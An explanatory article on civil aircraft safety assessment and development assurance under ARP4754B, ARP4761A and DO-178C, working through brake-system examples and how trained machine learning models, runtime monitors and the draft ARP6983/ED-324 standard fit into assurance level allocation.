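# Aircraft safety assessment and development assurance for machine learning: ARP4754B, ARP4761A and DO-178C

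## How failures are classified before any software is written

In airworthiness certification, an aviation authority decides whether an aircraft design is safe enough to enter service. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. The manufacturer must show, among other things, that failures in the aircraft's systems, such as its brakes, flight controls and cockpit displays, will not endanger people more often than the rules allow. It does this through a system safety assessment, which the FAA defined in the Federal Register (2024) as a structured process for identifying the risks in a system's design and showing that the system meets its safety requirements.

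Before anyone writes brake-control code, safety engineers work out what would happen if the brakes stopped working, how bad that would be, and how rigorously the developers must therefore work. The software standard, DO-178C, takes that required level of rigour as given. This division of labour suits machine learning less well than conventional programs. Engineers can trace a conventional program's behaviour to written requirements, but a trained model learns its behaviour from example data, and they cannot trace each of its parameters to a requirement.

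### The rule and the documents beneath it

The rule for large aeroplanes is numbered 25.1309 in both part 25 of title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR) and EASA's certification specification CS-25. Under paragraph (b) of the US text, a catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable and must not result from any single failure, a hazardous one must be extremely remote, and a major one must be remote. The rule does not specify how to prove compliance. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out one acceptable method, and it relies heavily on documents written by industry committees.

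SAE International, a standards body for vehicle and aerospace engineers, publishes ARP4754B and ARP4761A as Aerospace Recommended Practices (ARPs). ARP4754B covers how to plan development, write requirements for the aircraft and its systems, and check both that the requirements are right and that the finished design meets them. ARP4761A covers safety assessment and explains each analysis. Aerospace America, a magazine of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, calls ARP4754 the "what to do" book and ARP4761 the "how to do it" book.

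Neither ARP4754B nor ARP4761A explains how to write software. SAE International's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (ARP4754B, 2023) refers the reader to DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware. Both come from RTCA, a US body that writes avionics standards, and both apply to items, meaning hardware or software elements with defined boundaries. The European body EUROCAE publishes equivalents: ED-79B for ARP4754B, ED-135 for ARP4761A, ED-12C for DO-178C and ED-80 for DO-254.

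*ARP4754B Explained*, a September 2026 guide from Jama Software, which makes requirements-management tools, describes how work passes back and forth between the two ARPs. Developers supply an architecture under ARP4754B, and safety engineers analyse it under ARP4761A and return safety requirements and assurance levels. Those levels determine which objectives of DO-178C or DO-254 each item must meet.

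None of these documents is law. The FAA calls its own circular voluntary and says it will consider other methods that an applicant proposes. *Release of ARP4754B* (Balashova, 2024), an article for the engineering firm DMD Solutions, argues that official recognition nevertheless raises the guideline to "mandatory" status. This overstates the legal position but reasonably describes practice, since a manufacturer that set ARP4754 aside would have to persuade the authority to accept an entire alternative process.

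### Severity and allowed probability

The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence that stops a part from working as intended. An error is a mistake by a designer, pilot or mechanic, and it can cause a failure but does not count as one. Safety engineers classify failure conditions, which are broader. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, its occupants or other people caused by one or more failures or errors, taking into account the phase of flight and the surrounding conditions. For example, having no brakes on landing is a failure condition, and several different failures, such as a burst hydraulic pipe, can lead to it.

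The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes and ties each to an allowed frequency.

| Class | Typical effect | Allowed frequency | Upper limit, average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers or cabin crew | No requirement | None |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ (for reference only) |
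| Major | Significant loss of margin or rise in workload, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too burdened to be reliable, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

The worse a failure condition's effect, the rarer the condition must be, and from minor upward each step in severity lowers the limit by a factor of a hundred. The average probability per flight hour is the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur over the whole life of every aeroplane of the type, divided by the total hours those aeroplanes fly. In an imaginary fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes, each flying 60,000 hours in its life, a condition at the minor limit would occur about 60 times on every aeroplane. A condition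 at the major limit would occur 600 times across the fleet, so many aeroplanes would never have it, and one at the hazardous limit would occur six times across the fleet. At the catastrophic limit the expected number for the whole fleet is 0.06, which is what "not anticipated to occur" means in practice.

These limits are approximate. Component failure data are seldom precise, and the FAA interprets "on the order of" loosely. A calculated result may exceed the limit by a factor of two for a remote condition, or three for an extremely remote or extremely improbable one, and still comply. Applicants do not need to calculate anything for minor conditions.

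The figure of 10⁻⁹ has a rather homely origin. In the 1960s, when British regulators were certifying Concorde, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Adding up every hazard on the aircraft to check the total proved onerous, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

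10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The figure of one hundred was assumed for convenience. The FAA has kept the resulting values because aircraft designed to them have been acceptably safe in service, but it warns that they are not targets for the accident rate. It also warns that a low calculated probability is not enough by itself. If experience indicates that a catastrophic condition can happen, a calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ does not make the design acceptable. A single failure that leads to catastrophe is normally unacceptable, however improbable it is.

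### From lost brakes to a safety requirement

According to Balashova, SAE's worked example covers the wheel brake system of a hypothetical aeroplane, the S18, in two matching appendices, one in ARP4754B for development and one in ARP4761A for safety. Simpler, invented figures are enough to follow wheel braking through the assessment.

The work begins with a functional hazard assessment (FHA) of the whole aircraft. It starts from a list of what the aircraft must do, such as slow down on the ground. The engineers ask how each function could be lost or could misbehave. The aircraft might not decelerate at all, might decelerate more on one side than the other, or might brake during take-off when nobody commanded it. For each case they record the effects and assign a class. They can do this first because the analysis doesn't depend on how the designers will build the brakes. Assigning a class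 takes judgement, and the class can change with the circumstances. A wet runway makes lost braking worse, while a crew that learns of the loss in time may divert to a longer runway. The FAA asks applicants to consider both a crew that acts in time and one that acts late or not at all.

The preliminary aircraft safety assessment comes next. It examines how several systems in a proposed aircraft architecture could together cause each classified condition. For example, wheel brakes, thrust reversers and ground spoilers all help to stop an aeroplane. Losing one may be tolerable, but losing all three may kill people, so the assessment's output includes requirements that they must not share a vulnerable supply. The assessment also allocates safety requirements to each system. The FAA warns that conditions that look minor or major on their own can be hazardous or catastrophic in combination.

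In the system-level FHA, the engineers then ask the same questions about the wheel brake system alone. Suppose they classify total loss of wheel braking on landing as hazardous, because the reversers and spoilers still work but the aeroplane may leave the end of the runway. The limit is then 10⁻⁷. Braking matters only for a minute or so of each flight, and the FAA applies the limit per flight when a condition arises only in certain phases. The engineers therefore cannot spread the risk over a ten-hour journey, and total loss of braking may occur at most once in ten million flights.

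At this point the preliminary system safety assessment (PSSA) turns the limit into requirements on parts. Its inputs are the system FHA and a proposed design, and its usual instrument is the fault tree, a diagram that starts from the unwanted event and works down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Let the design have a normal braking channel and a separate backup, so that total loss needs both to fail. If the two are independent, their probabilities multiply:

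P(total loss) = P(normal channel fails) × P(backup unavailable) = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per flight

The designers now have a budget for each channel. The backup's share has a further consequence, since a backup that sits idle can break without anyone noticing. The FAA expects the applicant first to remove such hidden failures as far as practical, for instance by adding a monitor. Where that is impractical, one accepted way to limit the exposure is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks at or below 1/1000. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours therefore needs a check at least every 100 hours. What began as the phrase "loss of braking" has become a set of verifiable requirements:

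- Total loss of wheel braking on landing shall not exceed 10⁻⁷ per flight.
- The normal channel shall fail on no more than one flight in 10,000.
- Maintenance staff or an automatic test shall check the backup every 100 flight hours.
- The two channels shall share no hydraulic supply, electrical supply or pipe route.

If the engineers had classified the condition as catastrophic, the normal channel's budget with the same backup would have been 10⁻⁶, a hundred times tighter. A judgement made in the FHA, before any design exists, can therefore decide whether a design is feasible.

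The multiplication is valid only if the channels are independent, and common cause analysis tests whether they are. It runs alongside the other steps and has three parts. Zonal safety analysis examines what shares a physical space, such as two brake lines in one wheel bay. Particular risk analysis takes events from outside the system, such as a burst tyre or a bird strike, and traces everything they could damage at once. Common mode analysis looks for a shared weakness, such as a specification mistake, a manufacturing fault or a maintenance error repeated on both channels. The output is either evidence of independence or a new requirement for separation. The FAA treats any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent as a single failure.

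Once the design exists, engineers carry out the system safety assessment, in which they replace the budgeted failure rates with rates for the actual parts. These rates often come from a failure modes and effects analysis, which works upward from each component to the aircraft. Nobody can list every internal fault in a modern microcircuit, so analysts work with functional failures and compensate with conservative assumptions. If the backup fails five times as often as planned, the probability of total loss rises to 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the designers must improve the part or check it every 20 hours. Finally, an aircraft safety assessment gathers the results for all systems and compares them with the original aircraft-level conditions.

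The method does not cover some brake failures. The FAA exempts single brake-system failures covered by section 25.735(b)(1) from 25.1309(b), because they could occur in circumstances so varied that no structured analysis could determine their outcome or frequency. Instead of limiting the probability of such a failure, section 25.735(b)(1) limits its effect to a doubling of the stopping distance. The exemption is narrow, and 25.1309(b) applies again if a broken brake line also affects the ground spoilers.

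### Why parts get probabilities and mistakes get levels

Hydraulic valves wear out, and engineers can estimate how often one will fail from the service records of thousands of similar valves. Adding a second valve helps because the two will rarely fail on the same flight.

A mistake in a requirement or a program behaves differently because it is present in every copy from the first day and has an effect whenever the triggering conditions arise. If both brake channels run the same faulty code, both fail together, and multiplying 10⁻⁴ by 10⁻³ no longer gives the probability of losing both. Testing cannot find every such mistake either. The FAA accepts exhaustive testing for simple systems. For integrated or complex systems, it considers such testing either impossible, because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical, because it would require too many tests.

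Development assurance is the substitute. EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024) uses the ED-79B definition, which describes it as planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors so that the system meets its safety objectives. The worse the possible effect of a failure, the more rigorous this work must be, with development assurance levels ranging from A, the most rigorous, down to E. The idea entered European airworthiness regulation in 2003, after an FAA advisory group warned in 1998 that techniques for conventional systems might not cover highly integrated ones.

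A level describes how developers worked, not a measured failure rate, so level A does not mean that software fails once in a billion hours. The FAA applies its probability values only to contributors it calls "statistically controllable", and it does not assign probabilities to flight crew errors either. A trained model is hard to place in this scheme because it is a product of development but also has an error rate that engineers can measure on test data.

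### The December 2023 revisions

SAE released ARP4754B and ARP4761A together on 20 December 2023, and EUROCAE issued its equivalents. This was the first revision of ARP4761 since 1996. Mike Noorman, who chairs S-18, the SAE committee responsible for both documents, told Aerospace America before the release that the aim was to leave "no question" about the interfaces between the system process and the safety process.

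Most of the change to ARP4754 is therefore reorganization. The general principles for assigning assurance levels stay in ARP4754B, while the detailed procedure and the details of safety assessment have moved to ARP4761A. ARP4754A already called for a preliminary aircraft safety assessment, and ARP4761A now supplies the method for aircraft-level assessments, which the 1996 edition of ARP4761 lacked. ARP4761A also describes model-based safety analysis and cascading effects analysis. In model-based safety analysis, engineers build a computable model of how a system behaves when parts of it fail, and use it to identify dangerous combinations of failures. Cascading effects analysis traces how the consequences of one initial failure spread through connected systems.

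Balashova reports that ARP4754A required at least three methods to validate the requirements of a level A function: traceability, engineering review, and either analysis, modelling or testing. ARP4754B keeps traceability and review, and adds the others only where those two are not enough. Development plans must now explain how the team will find and mitigate unintended behaviour, for example by testing with inputs outside the expected range. Every modification also needs a documented impact analysis. The committee deferred larger changes to a future Revision C.

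As far as public sources show, neither revision mentions machine learning. It is not among the subjects that SAE International says ARP4754B leaves to other documents, which range from software to airworthiness security. It is also absent from the changes that Balashova and Jama Software report, including the new methods in ARP4761A. This is consistent with Noorman's account that the committee deliberately kept cybersecurity out of both revisions and tends to hold back on emerging subjects that have not reached industry consensus. Leaving machine learning out does not exempt it from failure classification, because an aircraft-level FHA classifies lost braking the same way whether a valve, a program or a trained model caused it.

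Official recognition of the new texts is patchy. The FAA's 2011 circular, *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems*, recognises ARP4754A by name, and the FAA still lists it as active. The FAA's 2024 circular on 25.1309 cites ARP4754 and ARP4761 without revision letters and refers readers to the latest versions, which implies the 2023 texts. Jama Software quotes 2026 FAA issues lists as saying that the 2011 circular "addresses required aspects of ARP4754B". This suggests that the FAA accepts ARP4754B in practice, though it has not revised the circular.

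EASA has been more explicit about ARP4754B but no clearer about ARP4761A. In a December 2024 memorandum, it names ED-79B as the standard it currently recognises as an acceptable means of compliance. The memorandum is non-binding, however, and its scope excludes the safety assessment process, so the recognition does not extend to ED-135. The latest CS-25 amendment on EASA's list dates from 19 December 2023, the day before ARP4754B and ARP4761A were published. Jama Software finds firmer recognition in EASA documents for some unmanned aircraft, and concludes that an applicant with a large aeroplane has guidance to cite but no formally adopted means of compliance.

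In June 2026 the two standards bodies issued a notice clarifying points of ARP4754B that users might misread. EUROCAE's *New Publication* (2026) announced it as ER-035, developed jointly with S-18. SAE International lists it under two numbers. Its public catalogue lists the *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) as AIR4757, issued on 11 June, while an SAE test server lists the same *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) as AIR1258, with 42 pages and an issue date of 8 July. Neither entry mentions a renumbering, and Jama Software was still using AIR4757 in September. AIR4757 is therefore the number to cite, although SAE may have changed it, since the other entry has a later date. The notice contains only recommendations and does not change any regulatory requirement.

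## How assurance levels are assigned and passed to software

### From failure condition to item

Safety engineers assign each aircraft function a function development assurance level (FDAL) based on the worst failure condition the function can contribute to. A catastrophic condition leads to level A, a hazardous one to B, a major one to C and a minor one to D. A function whose failure has no safety effect gets E. Suppose engineers class total loss of wheel braking on landing as hazardous and uncommanded braking at take-off speed as catastrophic. Loss alone would require level B, but the braking function gets A because its FDAL must satisfy every failure condition.

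Each piece of hardware or software that implements the function then gets an item development assurance level (IDAL). If one computer running one program controls the brakes, an error in that program can cause uncommanded braking on its own, so the program's IDAL equals the function's FDAL. An item that serves several functions takes the highest level that any of them requires. Engineers can set the FDAL from the functional hazard assessment, but to set the IDAL they need a proposed architecture, and therefore the preliminary system safety assessment.

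Beland (2008) presented this procedure in *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* at an FAA conference, while SAE's committee was still drafting ARP4754A, the edition before the current one. The faults Beland listed in earlier practice included assigning levels without rigorous safety analysis and wrongly tying them to probabilities. Some classes of small aeroplane may use lower levels than the severity of a failure would normally require. Under the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the agency's plan for approving AI in aircraft, level D may be enough for a system on a small uncrewed aircraft even if its failure could lead to loss of control.

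### When architecture lowers a level

Level A development is costly, and designers can avoid some of it if no single error can cause the failure condition. To check this, engineers list the functional failure sets, which are groups of failures or errors, called members, that together produce the failure condition. Sorokos, Papadopoulos and colleagues, in *Automating Allocation of Development Assurance Levels*, equate these sets with the minimal cut sets of a fault tree, the smallest combinations of basic failures that produce the tree's top event.

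An aircraft might have a normal braking channel and a separate backup. Total loss of braking requires both channels to fail, so it has one functional failure set with two members. Uncommanded braking can result from a fault in just one channel, because either can apply the brakes by itself. Each channel is therefore a separate set for that failure, and the backup does not lower the assurance level of either.

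When a set has two or more independent members, the engineers may choose between two ways of spreading the level:

| Failure condition | Single member, or no independence | One member carries the full level | Two members share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One at A, others no lower than C | Two at B, others no lower than C |
| Hazardous | B | One at B, others no lower than D | Two at C, others no lower than D |
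| Major | C | One at C, others at the level their own effects require | Two at D, others at the level their own effects require |

SAE sells the standard, but two public accounts of it agree. The table follows Beland's slides on the draft. For the published ARP4754A, Sorokos and colleagues number the levels from E = 0 to A = 4 and state the rule for a set of level k:

- one member at k or above, and all others at k − 2 or above; or
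- two members at k − 1 or above, and all others at k − 2 or above.

A catastrophic condition has k = 4, so either one member is assigned level A or two are assigned level B, and the rest are no lower than C. These options are probably unchanged in ARP4761A, which now contains the detailed procedure, but an applicant should check the current text.

Each member must also meet the level required for any failure condition that its own errors could cause alone. If an error in one braking channel could cause a hazardous condition by itself, the channel's developers would have to work to level B even where the table allowed level C.

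Both ways of spreading the level require independence, which has two forms in ARP4754A. Functional independence means that the members perform different functions with different requirements, so one mistaken requirement cannot make both fail. Wheel brakes and thrust reversers, for example, can be functionally independent. Item independence means that the members have different designs, so they do not share a coding error or a faulty design tool. Two brake computers with separately designed hardware and software have item independence, but they lack functional independence if their designers worked from the same braking requirements.

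Engineers need functional independence to lower an FDAL and item independence to lower an IDAL. The two brake computers therefore keep an FDAL of A, and the team writes and checks their shared requirements at that level. Only their IDALs can be lowered, to A and C or to B and B. If two independent functions run on one computer, that computer keeps the full IDAL.

Where both forms of independence exist, Beland warns engineers to check the combinations of FDAL and IDAL. For example, the brakes might have an FDAL of A and an IDAL of C, and the reversers an FDAL of C and an IDAL of A. A coding error in the brakes could then coincide with a requirements error in the reversers, and neither would have received level A scrutiny, even though each level C assignment is matched by a level A assignment in the other system.

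Designers may also take credit for an architecture only once. Otherwise, a team could split level A into two Bs, then treat each B as a fresh hazardous condition and split it into two Cs, so that four level C items would implement a function whose failure is catastrophic. Beland mocked this arithmetic as "DALgebra". The draft prevented it by requiring engineers to stay in the same row of the table however often they subdivide the function. Even with two level B items, the team must still develop and integrate the overall function at level A.

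The choice between the permitted options often depends on cost. In an example from Sorokos and colleagues, an item costs 50 units to develop at level A, 40 at B and 20 at C, so one item at A and one at C cost 70 in total, while two at B cost 80. In real systems the sets overlap, each item's level must satisfy the rule for every set it belongs to, and there may be hundreds of thousands of allocations to consider. Their tool, HiP-HOPS, derives the sets from a model of the system and searches for a low-cost allocation that satisfies the rule.

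### What the software team receives and returns

System engineers give the software team two main inputs, the system requirements that the software must fulfil and the IDAL, which DO-178C calls the software level. The team turns the system requirements into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, and then into source code and tests. It records traces in both directions so that a reviewer can follow a system requirement down to the code that implements it and any line of code back to its purpose.

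The software team also sends derived requirements, which do not come from any system requirement, back to the system engineers. For example, brake programmers might decide to ignore any wheel-speed reading that drops implausibly fast, because the sensor is noisy. This might be harmless, or it might prevent the system from detecting a locked wheel. The software team cannot judge the effect on the aircraft, so the system engineers review the requirement in the safety assessment and may change the architecture or the assurance level.

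DO-178C contains no procedure for choosing the assurance level. Beland compared assurance activities under its predecessor, DO-178B, and placed functional hazard assessment, system safety assessment and common cause analysis only at the system level. DO-178C also doesn't assign software a failure probability, so even a level A program has no probability of its own in the fault tree. In a comment that EASA published on a proposed rule change, Airbus said that applicants can take credit from architecture, but that assigning a level is not itself a safety objective.

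The level does change how much evidence the team must produce:

| Software level | Objectives | Objectives requiring independence | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Statement, decision, and modified condition/decision |
| B | 69 | 18 | Statement and decision |
| C | 62 | 5 | Statement |
| D | 26 | 2 | None |

Independence here means that someone other than the author must check the work. Structural coverage measures how much of the code the requirements-based tests have exercised. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once. Decision coverage also requires them to make every decision come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage adds the requirement that tests show each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. If spoilers deploy only when the wheels are on the ground, the speed is high and the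 pilot has armed them, four well-chosen tests out of the eight possible combinations can show this.

Moving an item from level A to level C removes only nine objectives, but it removes 25 of the 30 independent checks and the two more demanding kinds of coverage. The number of objectives falls much more between levels C and D.

A trained model can receive an assurance level in the same way as a program. In its AI roadmap, the FAA accepts ARP4754A and ARP4761 as a starting point for assigning the level, but considers the existing software and hardware guidance inadequate for the work that follows, because designers cannot trace the model's parameters to requirements.

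Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that structural coverage also loses much of its value, because data determine a machine learning component's behaviour more than instructions do. A typical neural network's code performs much the same multiplications and additions for every image, so one test can execute nearly every statement whether or not the network recognises the runway.

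### A constructed example: a trained model at level C

If developers cannot yet show that a model meets level A, they can try to design the system so that the model doesn't have to. In a hypothetical airliner that lands automatically, a guidance function sends the autopilot the aeroplane's distance from the runway centreline. Undetected wrong guidance just before touchdown would be catastrophic, so the function's FDAL is A.

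A trained model estimates the position from camera images. A conventional channel computes it from a radio beam transmitted at the runway. A monitor compares the model's estimate with a satellite position and switches the autopilot to the radio channel if the two disagree too much. Assume for now that all three are independent. Wrong guidance can then reach the autopilot in three ways:

| Functional failure set | One member at A | Two members at B |
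|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong and the monitor accepts its estimate | Monitor A, model C | Monitor B, model B |
| The model is wrong, the monitor rejects it, and the radio channel is also wrong | Radio channel A, model C | Radio channel B, model B |
| The monitor rejects a correct estimate and the radio channel is wrong | Radio channel A, monitor at least C | Radio channel B, monitor B |

The model can be at level C only if both the monitor and the radio channel are at A. If two members were at B instead, the model would have to be at B too. A second independent monitor would give the first set three members, so both monitors could drop to B, but the radio channel would still need A. The radio channel must therefore be able to guide the whole landing alone, and its software must meet all 71 objectives.

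*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same allocation for this kind of design, known as runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches a less trusted function during flight and switches to a trusted backup when it detects a problem. The paper notes that this reverses an allocation ARP4754A allows for conventional systems, with the primary channel at level A and the backup at level C. Beland's draft advised giving the higher level to the member with the higher availability when the two differ greatly, so a level A backup should not be one that is often out of service. Many runways have no radio beams, and there the model would have no backup and would need level A itself.

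Assigning level C also depends on how quickly the monitor acts. If a wrong estimate could push the aeroplane into a hazardous position before the switch, the model's own effects would require level B.

### Testing the allocation

Fenn and colleagues attach three conditions to placing the model at C:

- Designers have not already taken credit for the same architecture at a higher level, such as the whole system.
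- The monitor correctly detects every failure condition of the model under all operating conditions.
- No failure condition of the model can make the monitor fail.

They think designers may be able to meet the last condition by isolating the monitor from the model, but they are unsure whether a design with machine learning can meet the first two.

Detection is the hardest part. In the landing example, a simple range check would reject an estimate of four kilometres from the centreline but accept one of five metres when the true distance was fifteen. To catch that ten-metre error, the monitor must estimate the position almost as accurately as the model does, so it may be as hard to develop as the model.

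The monitor could instead check whether the model is working in the conditions its designers prepared it for. This requires a complete description of those conditions, which is difficult to write when the inputs are camera images of the outside world. Many detectors of unfamiliar inputs are themselves trained models, so the designers would need one trained model at level A to keep another at level C. Some images that look ordinary also lead the model to a wrong answer, and Fenn and colleagues note that a monitor for such cases is difficult even to specify.

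Runtime assurance has a track record in aviation. Fenn and colleagues call the evidence compelling and cite an automatic system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. That hazard is comparatively easy to define because a computer can compare the predicted flight path with a terrain map. This evidence supports using a monitor when engineers can define danger without repeating the model's task, but it is weaker support for monitoring perception.

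The allocation depends on the model and its monitor being independent, and shared inputs can undermine that independence. If both used the same camera, fog could mislead both at once. Even with separate cameras, a shared program that crops and scales the images would have to meet level A, although designers might prefer to treat it as part of the level C model. Fenn and colleagues therefore consider giving the monitor its own sensors. They also report an objection from Jha, Rushby and Shankar, who expect the primary system to perceive better than the monitor and would have the monitor build a model of the surroundings from the same inputs. Fenn and colleagues leave that design for later assessment.

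A model and its monitor can fail from a common cause even if they use separate sensors. For example, engineers might label the training images using a survey of runway positions, and the monitor might use the same survey to convert its satellite reading into a distance from the centreline. An error in the survey would then make both outputs wrong in the same way. The model and the monitor share no hardware or software, so an engineer who looked only for shared parts would miss their dependence on the survey. The common cause analysis therefore has to cover training data and labels as well as wiring and code.

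The FAA treats runtime assurance as a research subject and lists three questions that its advocates must answer:

- Did the designers build the evaluation model correctly? This presumably means the model by which the monitor judges the output.
- If the secondary system can guarantee safe performance, why is it only the backup?
- How much confidence is there that the secondary system can in fact guarantee it?

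The second question is hard to answer for the landing example, because a radio channel that can land the aeroplane at level A leaves little need for the camera. It is easier to answer if the backup only abandons the landing and climbs away, which keeps the aeroplane safe without doing the model's job. Fenn and colleagues accept that such a reduced capability may be enough in some contexts. The monitor would have to act while the aeroplane could still climb away, and an airline would not tolerate a model that caused an abandoned landing on one approach in ten.

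ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance design for uncrewed aircraft. In a version that Damour and colleagues proposed in 2021, neural networks handle most situations and a conventional lookup table handles those in which the networks perform poorly. The networks save memory and power, but each input goes to either the networks or the table, so neither protects against an error in the other. Fenn and colleagues conclude that every part inherits the full assurance level, and that including conventional software does not reduce it.

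Later work has not settled these questions. The final report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assessed runtime assurance among other mitigations and recommended new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, which sets out a first set of objectives and not definitive guidance, allows no reduction of assurance level for items inside a machine learning constituent (MLC). An MLC consists of the trained models and the data processing they need. A designer therefore cannot assign lower levels to two differently trained networks in the same constituent on the grounds that they check each other. The monitor and the radio channel in the landing example are outside the constituent, so the restriction does not appear to prevent designers from taking credit for them.

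## Placing machine learning between the system and the software

### Where the chain breaks

The safety process can still assign an assurance level to a camera-based landing aid. The difficulty comes at the next step, when designers write requirements for the item that will contain the trained model. The FAA explains in its AI roadmap that designers cannot derive these from higher-level requirements, because training produces the lowest-level requirements directly. Those requirements are the network itself, which may contain thousands of weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs.

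Traceability breaks at one point, between the system requirements and the definition of the neural network. Engineers can trace a system requirement such as "estimate the distance from the runway centreline to within two metres" up to the aircraft function it serves. They can also trace source code up to the network's definition, because the code only has to carry out the multiplications and additions in that definition. But nobody can trace the definition to the two-metre requirement, or identify the weights that handle a wet runway.

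Structural coverage fails for a related reason. Testers use it to find code that the requirements-based tests never reach, which may do something nobody asked for or point to a missing requirement or test. In a common type of network, each unit computes

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x values are its inputs, the w values its weights and b a constant. The only decision in this code is whether the sum exceeds zero, and among thousands of units a single image will almost certainly produce both outcomes. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input covered all of the code. Developers can therefore meet the coverage objectives and still learn almost nothing about unintended behaviour.

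Failure modes and effects analysis is also harder, because engineers may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance. The FAA suggests extensive stress tests of the item, followed by further tests of the system and the aircraft.

In 2019 SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee, known as G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE, to work on these problems. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021), compares existing system, software and hardware standards with typical machine learning development and outlines what a new standard would need.

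Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer summarise the committee's concerns in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Gaps in training data can cause behaviour that conventional verification is poor at detecting, and a model's statistical performance brings uncertainty into the deterministic systems around it. They list ARP4754B and ARP4761A among the standards not designed for machine learning development, so the 2023 revisions did not resolve the problem. Dmitriev and colleagues note that AIR6988 identifies gaps but does not examine each standard's individual objectives.

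### The machine learning constituent

The committee's proposed solution is a new standard, which SAE numbers ARP6983 and EUROCAE numbers ED-324. It is still a draft, and the fullest public account of it is SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on Draft 7 that the committee presented at an FAA meeting in August 2025. Details may have changed since.

The draft leaves system development and safety assessment largely unchanged and makes no changes to DO-178C or DO-254. Between the system processes and these two standards, it adds a layer for the machine learning constituent (MLC), which the committee treats as a single entity for assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues compare this layer to DO-297, the guidance for shared aircraft computers that host several functions, which also sits between the system and its items.

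An MLC can contain items (category 1) or be part of an item (category 2). In category 1, the MLC of a landing aid might comprise one program that crops camera images, a dedicated chip that runs the network and another program that converts the result into metres. In category 2, the cropping, the network and the conversion might all run inside one program that also contains conventional code, for example to check that the camera is switched on. That conventional code would follow DO-178C from start to finish.

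Engineers usually draw aircraft development as a V, with requirements descending on the left and tests ascending on the right. The draft joins two Vs into a W:

1. System engineers allocate requirements and an assurance level to the constituent, using ARP4754B and ARP4761A.
2. The machine learning team writes the constituent's own requirements, defines its logical architecture and checks that both are correct and complete.
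3. The team collects and prepares data and divides them into training, validation and test sets.
4. The team trains the model, then verifies the model, the datasets and the description of the data processing against their requirements. This completes the first V.
5. In the second V, software and hardware teams implement the constituent under DO-178C and DO-254, and engineers integrate it and verify the result up to system level.

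The software team thus receives a verified model and writes code that traces to it, much as it would with any other detailed design. The W does not restore the link between weights and requirements, so learning assurance relies instead on evidence that the data were suitable, that the team controlled the training, and that the model performs as required on unseen data. EASA's guidance also uses a W, but with conventional system development as the upper V and learning as the lower one.

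### Checking that the aircraft runs the model the engineers trained

Engineers train models on powerful computers, using software that may be unsuitable for certified avionics, but the aircraft runs them on much more limited hardware. To make a model fit, engineers may store each weight with fewer digits or translate the network for a specialised chip. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on one such chip design and its compiler, lists verifiable preservation of the model's meaning as a certification requirement.

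According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, engineers cannot verify this fidelity item by item and must assess it after integration. Some invented figures for the landing aid illustrate why. Suppose the requirement allows an error of 2 metres and the trained model never errs by more than 1.5 metres on the test images. The cropping program may shift an image by one pixel, which its own requirements permit. The chip's shorter numbers may change the network's output by 0.2 metres, which the chip's requirements also permit. If a one-pixel shift moves the estimate by 0.5 metres, the worst case is

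1.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2 metres

The constituent can miss its requirement even though both items have passed their own tests. Engineers would find this only by running the whole constituent on the test images and comparing the results with those of the original model.

A similar objective in EASA's concept paper requires applicants to document every conversion between the training and operating environments and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. If they later change the operating hardware, they must analyse the impact, because the earlier certification does not automatically apply to the new hardware.

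### The limits and status of the first issue

The first issue covers only supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples labelled with the right answer. Training must finish before the model enters service, and the model may not adapt afterwards. Information security and human factors are out of scope. The committee capped the assurance level at C, or the equivalent for air traffic equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that its members, who include regulators, had not agreed on initial guidance for levels A and B.

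Because of the cap, the choice between architectures can determine whether designers can use the standard. The committee's slides express the limit as an item level, so the draft would apparently cover a landing model at level C with an independent monitor and a radio channel both at level A. If the designers instead chose level B for the model, they could not use the standard.

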